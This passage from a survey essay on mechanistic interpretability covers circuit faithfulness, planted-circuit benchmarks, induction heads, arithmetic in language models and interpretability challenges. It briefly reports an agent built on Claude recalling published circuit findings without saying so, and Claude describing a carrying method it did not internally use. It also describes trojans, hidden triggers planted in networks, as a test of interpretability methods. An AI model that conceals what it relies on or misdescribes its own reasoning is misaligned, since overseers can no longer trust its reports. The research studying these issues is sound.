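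Yao and colleagues also make a narrower claim than studies that look for the whole mechanism. They describe their circuit as one route by which the model carries the subject's number, and they know of another head and other neurons that contribute. A claim about one step may hold for more sentences than a claim about the whole path from prompt to answer. Yet even this step changed during training. Two other heads carried most of the information early on, when the model was already about as accurate as it would be at the end.

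### Failures within a template

A circuit can also behave differently from the model on prompts from the same template. Miller and colleagues found extreme differences between prompts in the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite 2024 work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found that this circuit can fail systematically on some harmless inputs.

Wu and colleagues argue that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. Such scores appeared even when each prompt had its own circuit, so averaging over different prompts couldn't be the main cause. The problem is again that faithfulness is a ratio whose denominator, the change in the full model's preference between a prompt and its counterfactual, can be close to zero. If the full model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's changes by 0.21, the faithfulness is 2,100 per cent, although the two changes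 differ by only 0.2. Across many prompts, the worst scores tended to occur where the full model's preference changed least. The plain difference between circuit and model tended to be larger where the model's preference changed more.

This is a good reason not to reject a circuit because of a few enormous percentages, but the prompts that produce them still matter. "The key from the cabinets" and "The keys from the cabinets" need opposite verb forms. If the model's preference hardly changes between them, it must either get one wrong or give the two verb forms almost equal probability after both. A difference of 0.2 can then change which form is more probable. So the circuit may be least reliable on the mistakes people most want to explain.

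Circuit studies often leave out the model's mistakes. Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, and Rai and colleagues used only tasks that a model could do reasonably well. This is sensible for studying how a model succeeds, but a circuit can explain an error only if it makes the same error, and an average over mostly correct answers is weak evidence of whether it does. It would be interesting to know whether the indirect-object circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's failures on sentences about "the keys".

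Circuits can still help explain some errors. Wang and colleagues predicted from their circuit that GPT-2 small would have trouble when both names occur twice, and it did. Both names also occur twice in one of Rai and colleagues' variants, which adds that Mary was talking on the phone before John gave the drink. GPT-2 small was right on 68 per cent of these prompts, compared with about 99 per cent of ordinary ones. Qwen and Llama were right almost every time, so an explanation of GPT-2 small's errors wouldn't predict theirs. In earlier work cited by Rai and colleagues, on how models close brackets in computer code, errors occurred when faulty mechanisms overshadowed sound ones. A circuit derived only from correct answers could easily miss the faulty mechanisms.

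### What a study needs to vary

To support a claim about a whole task, researchers can vary everything their explanation treats as irrelevant. If a model finds the receiver by detecting a repeated name, it shouldn't matter who comes first, how far apart the two mentions are, how many people are named or whether the verb is passive. Changing the places and objects is a much weaker test, because few people would expect the mechanism to depend on them.

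Researchers should hold out some templates when finding the circuit, then test it on those. They should test transfer in both directions and with the strict method, since success in one direction may only mean that one circuit includes the other. Repeated runs on the same template show how much two circuits differ by chance. Separate scores for each template are more informative than an overall average, which could be high because the circuit works very well on the most common type of sentence.

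Wu and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to define a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Each task would then have one circuit by definition, and researchers would have to find out which prompts belong to each task. Wu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do this yet. Rai and colleagues' grouping program is one attempt, but so far it works reliably only when the differences are large.

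Natural sentences are harder to use than templates because each one needs a counterpart that differs in only one way. Yao and colleagues wrote the counterparts for their 80 Wikipedia examples by hand. This is manageable for agreement, where a change such as "key" to "keys" is usually enough. For indirect objects, a researcher would have to find sentences in which one name recurs and only one other person could be the receiver, then change a name without making the rest of the passage inconsistent.

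## Do methods and findings from toy tasks carry over to large language models?

Toy tasks can contribute methods, such as a program that searches for circuits, and findings, such as the discovery that a network adds numbers by combining waves. A method may work on a large language model even if none of the findings hold there, so it makes sense to judge the two separately.

A circuit-finding program is hard to judge on a language model because nobody knows the true circuit. Researchers have often compared a program's output with a circuit that people found by hand, such as Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification. But that circuit is incomplete, so when the program's output differs from it, either could be wrong. The alternative is to build a known circuit into a network and check whether the program finds it.

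### Networks with a planted circuit

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The compiler works out which values each variable can take. It turns each operation into the corresponding MLP layer or attention head, then arranges these parts so that every result is computed before another part uses it. Each variable gets directions in the residual stream that nothing else uses.

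One of the programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the input "xacx", the MLP layer marks the letters 1, 0, 0, 1, and an attention head averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Anyone who tests an interpretability method on this network therefore knows exactly what the method should find.

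Compiled weights are unusually easy to read. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover a compiled network's program from its weights. The model reproduced the program exactly in more than 30 per cent of test cases, and more than 70 per cent of its programs did the same thing as the original. This result depends on the tidy form of the weights. Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and each variable has its own direction, whereas variables in trained networks often share directions. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks by looking for nonzero values.

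To get more realistic test cases, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (*INTERPBENCH*, 2024) trained new networks to implement the compiled circuits. They assigned each step of a program to an attention head or MLP layer. During training, they ran the network on one input but replaced an assigned component's output with its output on a second input. They made the same swap in the compiled network and penalised any difference between the two results. Suppose the first input is "xac", whose final answer is 1/3, and the second is "xxc". If the component holds the marks, the swap changes them from 1, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 0, so the network should answer 2/3.

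These swaps don't stop the other components from influencing the answer, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped the outputs of components with no assigned step and penalised the network if its answer changed. Without this penalty, parts of the network outside the planted circuit often affected the output.

The resulting collection, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. In one example that Gupta and colleagues examined, the weights had much the same distribution as in a normally trained network. The planted circuit may still omit components that the network uses. Replacing the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages had no effect, but setting some of those outputs to zero did. Such a component may supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on, which the training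 procedure allows.

### What planted circuits reveal about methods

Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of their networks with planted circuits. One method, ACDC, intervenes on connections and keeps those that affect the output. Another, subnetwork probing, learns which parts of the network it can switch off. ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing on these networks, although an earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had shown no clear difference between the two.

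Some of this difference may come from how the networks were trained to contain their circuits. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in an activation. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right result. A method that would work on a normally trained network might therefore fail here.

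Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, scored methods on both a planted circuit and real language models, with indirect object identification as one of the tasks. For the planted circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5. For a real model, they measured the faithfulness *f* of circuits of different sizes and calculated

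distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

where *k* is the share of the model's connections in the circuit. A distance of 0 means that the circuits matched the full model's behaviour at every size.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
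| Estimating the effects from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Averaging several gradient estimates | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Looking for similar activations, without intervening | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Patching each connection separately gave the best result on GPT-2 small and the worst on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. The method that only looks for similar activations did almost as well as the gradient methods on the planted circuit, but much worse on both language models.

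Gupta and colleagues argue that InterpBench is useful as a minimum standard, because a method that can't find the circuit in such a simple network won't give faithful results in a state-of-the-art model. The patching result counts against this argument but doesn't refute it, because it comes from a single planted circuit and the two scores measure different things. A method could find connections that reproduce GPT-2 small's behaviour but aren't the ones the model normally uses, and only testing against the planted circuit would reveal this.

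Newer work, such as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), also uses compiled programs as cases where the algorithm is known. But every network in InterpBench contains only one algorithm, so these networks can't be used to test whether a method works on components that serve many purposes, as those in a language model do.

### Do circuits in trained models look like planted ones?

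Researchers can also use planted circuits to see how far other circuits fall short of the ideal. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. They used three strict statistical tests:

- *Equivalence:* the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs (between 40 and 60 per cent).
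- *Independence:* once the circuit has been removed, the rest of the model's scores should bear no relation to the full model's.
- *Minimality:* removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
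| Reversing a sequence | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Fraction of x's | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming the next variable in a Python docstring | small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year (greater-than) | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

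The planted circuits passed every test, those from small trained transformers passed some, and those from GPT-2 small passed none. This fits the view that circuits become less tidy as networks become larger and more general, but six circuits are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of the task.

The equivalence test is also strict. A circuit that scored 1 per cent below the full model on every input would fail, because it would score lower in every comparison, although most researchers would consider it excellent. A pass on the first two tests is limited evidence, because it means only that Shi and colleagues didn't find a significant departure from the ideal, and they did not study how often their tests would miss one.

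The two GPT-2 small circuits did better when Shi and colleagues compared them with random circuits. Each was more faithful than at least nine in ten random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model's connections. But the researchers could remove about half of the connections from the greater-than circuit and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness. The circuits therefore contain important parts of the mechanism, but also many connections that contribute little.

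Methods developed on toy tasks seem to carry over in part. They can locate components that matter in a language model, but they will probably not find a complete and minimal circuit of the kind Tracr produces.

### AI agents and published circuits

Researchers have begun to use AI agents to explain circuits, and they often test an agent by checking whether it reaches the same conclusions as a published study. But the agent's underlying model may have seen the study during training.

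Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. They gave it the components of a circuit, and it had to design experiments and explain what each component did. Across six published circuit analyses, its explanations often matched those of human researchers. But when they asked Claude about the circuit for indirect object identification without letting it run any experiments, it listed the groups of attention heads, their functions and many of the exact layer and head numbers.

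This was easy to miss because Claude did not mention during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original study. Its answers also contained mistakes, which might have suggested that it was working from the evidence alone.

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled versions of the same results. If Claude were only repeating the published circuit from memory, the shuffled results should hardly affect its answers. Its accuracy stayed about the same until they made up 70 per cent of the mixture, then fell sharply, so memory alone can't explain its success. Below that level, accuracy may have held steady because Claude filled gaps from memory or because it could still detect the real pattern despite the noise.

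Agreement with a published study is also a poor standard if the study is wrong. An earlier analysis had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of more varied text. It attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases.

Papers study the same few well-known toy tasks and circuits, which makes an agent more likely to recite a published explanation. Even when Claude didn't recall a study, it could sometimes guess a similar explanation from the task alone. Newly planted circuits would better test whether an agent can discover a mechanism, as long as the answers remain unpublished.

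### Induction heads

The best-known finding to carry over from very small models to large ones is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in its input. For example, it helps the model predict "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", because "ley" followed "Durs" the first time.

The simplest version needs two attention heads in different layers:

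1. At the first "ley", a head in an earlier layer looks one token back and records that "Durs" came before.
2. At the second "Durs", the induction head searches for a position with the record "Durs came before". It finds "ley" and raises that token's logit.

The record has to exist before the second head can search for it, so this version needs at least two layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic described this mechanism in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a study of transformers with no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention. The mechanism doesn't depend on particular words, so it can repeat a sequence of random tokens that never occurred in training, which gives researchers a simple way to look for such heads in any model.

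In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion weights on repeated random sequences of tokens. In all but the one-layer models, they found attention heads that attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token and made the model more likely to predict that token next. These induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head, one-layer models showed the same sudden improvement.

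The evidence is weaker for large models than for small ones. In small models without MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues ablated the heads and showed that the ability to use earlier text largely depended on them. For large models, their evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared together. A head that continues random sequences might also do something more complicated with ordinary sentences, and it might not find the earlier token by exactly the two steps above.

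Later work supports the more modest claim that language models contain induction heads and use them, as GPT-2 small does in the indirect-object circuit. Researchers learned from the two-layer models what kind of component to look for, but not that a larger model would also use it to locate a repeated name.

Induction may have carried over so well because repetition is common in all kinds of text. Models of any size benefit from predicting it, and attention offers a simple way to do so. Modular addition, by contrast, is rare in ordinary text.

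### How do language models add?

Ordinary addition is a more demanding test. It has a short rule and appears often in text. Researchers already knew that small networks trained on modular addition represent numbers as waves, and they also knew the method taught in school, which is to add the last digits and carry a 1 if the sum is 10 or more.

Mueller and colleagues studied how two language models, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B, add numbers, looking for the carried 1. For 17 + 25, the last digits add up to 12, so a person carries 1 and gets 42. For 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry. If a model stores the carry separately, copying it from the second sum into the first should remove the carried 1 and change the answer from 42 to 32. They searched each layer for a set of activations with this effect. The best result matched the predicted answer in 66 per cent of cases for Llama and 46 per cent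 for Gemma, and they consider Gemma's results no better than chance.

On simple multiple-choice questions, the search method found activations representing the position of the right answer with an accuracy of more than 90 per cent in both models. Flaws in the method therefore don't fully explain why it failed to find the carry. The models may have no separate carry, or they may store it in a form that the method can't detect. In the small recurrent networks that Michaud and colleagues turned into programs, by contrast, the carry bit was plainly visible in the hidden states.

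Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a fairly simple curve described the activations for each number, combining a straight line that tracks the number's size with waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They copied fitted versions of this curve into the models to check that the models used it. In their account, attention heads bring the curves for both numbers to the end of the prompt, and MLP layers combine them into the curve for the sum, much as in the Clock algorithm. They did not establish exactly how the neurons do this.

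Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave a different account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and traced arithmetic to around 1.5 per cent of the neurons in each of the later MLP layers. Many of these neurons implement a rule of thumb. One might be active when the result is between 150 and 180, and another when one of the numbers is even, and each raises the logits of the answers that fit its pattern. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them raise the logit of the correct one. Ablating the neurons for a particular rule made the model worse at the problems to which that rule applied.

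*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic's researchers replaced the model's MLP layers with a substitute that is easier to interpret and followed the contributions to the answer. One set of pathways estimated the sum as roughly 92, and another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5, without a separate step for carrying. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the carrying method taught in school.

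These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The activity of a set of neurons that responds to the last digit of the sum repeats every ten numbers. Any such pattern is a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, and three of these are among the periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. Neurons that respond to a range of results carry information about size, as do the straight line and the longest wave. The same activations could therefore look like waves to someone who studies a whole layer and like rules of thumb to someone who studies one neuron at a time. Anthropic's description of a rough estimate combined with an exact last digit is consistent with both.

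Researchers still disagree about the middle step. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the MLP layers approximately follow one trigonometric method for all sums, while Nikankin and colleagues think there is no single method, only many partial rules that together cover most cases. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. To settle it, someone would have to work out how individual neurons produce the waves for the sum, as Nanda and colleagues did for their one-layer network.

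The toy result gave researchers a reason to look for waves, and they found them. But it did not predict which periods the models would use, because these reflect the decimal system. Nor did it predict that the models would also track the size of the sum, which hardly matters in addition modulo 113, where 112 and 0 are neighbours.

### Casper's challenges

Researchers chose induction and addition themselves, so the worry about "streetlight interpretability" applies to both.

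In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, MIT researcher Stephen Casper describes an attempt to avoid this kind of selection. He trained two small networks on rules that he kept secret and challenged others to recover the rules, so the people explaining the networks could not pick an easy task. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges as a team.

The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes by a secret rule, which compared each image with one particular picture. Images very similar to the picture or very different from it belonged to one class, and those in between belonged to the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had developed detectors for the picture and "anti-detectors" for its opposite. Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. But he had published the picture as a hint,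 and another person found the rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network.

In the second challenge, a one-layer transformer sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. A program of about ten lines, with squares, square roots and several conditions, determined the correct class. For example, it added 3 to a running total if x² was less than 200√y. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover the program from the network, and argued that nobody realistically could. They showed that nearly all the computation happened in the network's first weights, which turn the numbers into activations, and that attention contributed very little. The network seemed to classify a pair according to nearby pairs instead of following the program's steps. Casper accepted their analysis as a solution "with an asterisk".

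This second case had most of the advantages of a toy task. The network was tiny, the investigators could list every possible input, and a short program generated the answers. But the investigators didn't know the program, and the network hadn't learned it. Casper concludes that work on tasks selected for being easy may encourage the mistaken belief that networks generally discover programs, when many may interpolate between examples. He therefore expects little from attempts to thoroughly understand large models on other tasks.

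Two small networks are not enough evidence for that conclusion. Whether the second challenge was a success also depends on the goal. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn failed to recover the rule behind the data, but they explained a good deal about the network, and if a network interpolates, an accurate explanation should include that. They left some things unexplained, such as why the network made mistakes only near the curved boundaries between regions. Casper had expected both challenges to last longer, although several other people who tried them got stuck.

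### Replies to the objection

Nanda defends toy models as a way to learn about networks and methods, but he accepts much of the criticism. Someone who replied to Casper made the related point that experiments on toy problems are easy to repeat and let researchers work on one difficulty at a time. They added that a new approach may need such a setting before it is good enough for anything larger, and that researchers can later discard the approaches that don't scale.

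This defence works only if researchers later test their findings at scale. They did so with induction heads, which they looked for in larger models within about a year. Casper thinks this has happened too rarely, and that toy problems and selected tasks help to explain why the field has been relatively unproductive. For later challenges he preferred trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a network to make it misbehave. A trojan gives researchers a known answer to look for, as a toy task does, but in a network that does a more realistic job. In a test on image classifiers, the best method let people pick the right trigger from eight options 49 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

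### Tasks and models in between

Another approach is to make the toy task harder in steps. *TinySQL* (Quirke, Neo and colleagues, 2025) does this with the task of turning requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. For example, "Show me the salary from employees" becomes `SELECT salary FROM employees`. The output follows strict rules and each request has one right answer, but the wording of the request can vary as ordinary language does. The dataset has three levels of SQL difficulty. In some versions, synonyms replace some names, so "earnings" may refer to a column called "salary", and one version has freer wording.

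Quirke and colleagues trained three existing language models, with 33 million, about 500 million and one billion weights, on these requests. They then looked for the attention heads each model needed.

| Model | Attention kept | Accuracy on the simplest requests |
|---|---|---|
| 33 million weights | 14 heads in two layers | 85.4% |
| 500 million weights | all heads in 14 layers | 71.6% |
| 1 billion weights | all heads in 14 layers | 82% |

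In the two larger models, keeping only the individual heads that the method identified gave an accuracy of 5 to 10 per cent, so the researchers kept every head in any layer with at least one important head. In the largest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the resulting circuit included 14 of the 16 layers and so excluded only two. Circuit-finding was already much less precise at a billion weights, even on a fairly simple task.

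Even in the smallest model, the important heads varied greatly between requests of the same kind. This resembles the dependence on templates in other language models, but here the prompts differed very little.

The work did have a practical benefit. Quirke and colleagues found that models trained on the basic requests copied column names from the request and ignored the description of the table, because the names were always the same in both places. The researchers added the synonym versions to block this shortcut. They also removed line breaks from the answers after finding that models relied on them and did badly when the format changed.

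Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead of the task. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero. This left each neuron with only a few connections, so there were fewer paths to trace. At the same pretraining performance, the circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models.

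In the circuit for closing a quotation with the matching mark, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then copies the type of mark to the position where the quotation should end. This explanation is about as clear as those of toy models, even though the network learned to predict code in general.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need a hundred to a thousand times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also chose simple tasks with clear answers, so the selection objection still applies to their results. Wu and colleagues later found that sparse training doesn't ensure that one circuit covers every template of a task.

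### How much a full explanation of a small model is worth

Researchers disagree about toy tasks partly because they want different things from interpretability. Some want to understand networks completely. Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, defends this goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and sees small, fully explained circuits as progress towards it. ARC's AlgZoo is based on a similar view. If nobody can fully explain a network with 432 weights, we have little reason to expect that anyone will fully explain one with billions, so it makes sense to work on the small one.

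Nanda's team at Google DeepMind judges a method pragmatically, by whether it helps with a measurable task on a real model. By this standard, a complete explanation of how a network does modular addition has little value unless it leads to something that works elsewhere. A method that explains only part of a large model can still be valuable if it helps detect or correct a fault.

Ambitious and pragmatic researchers can accept the same results from planted circuits and draw different conclusions. When a method fails to find a planted circuit, an ambitious researcher has a well-defined problem to solve, while a pragmatic researcher would first want to know whether the method also fails on the models people use. In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, failure on planted circuits did not always coincide with failure on those models.
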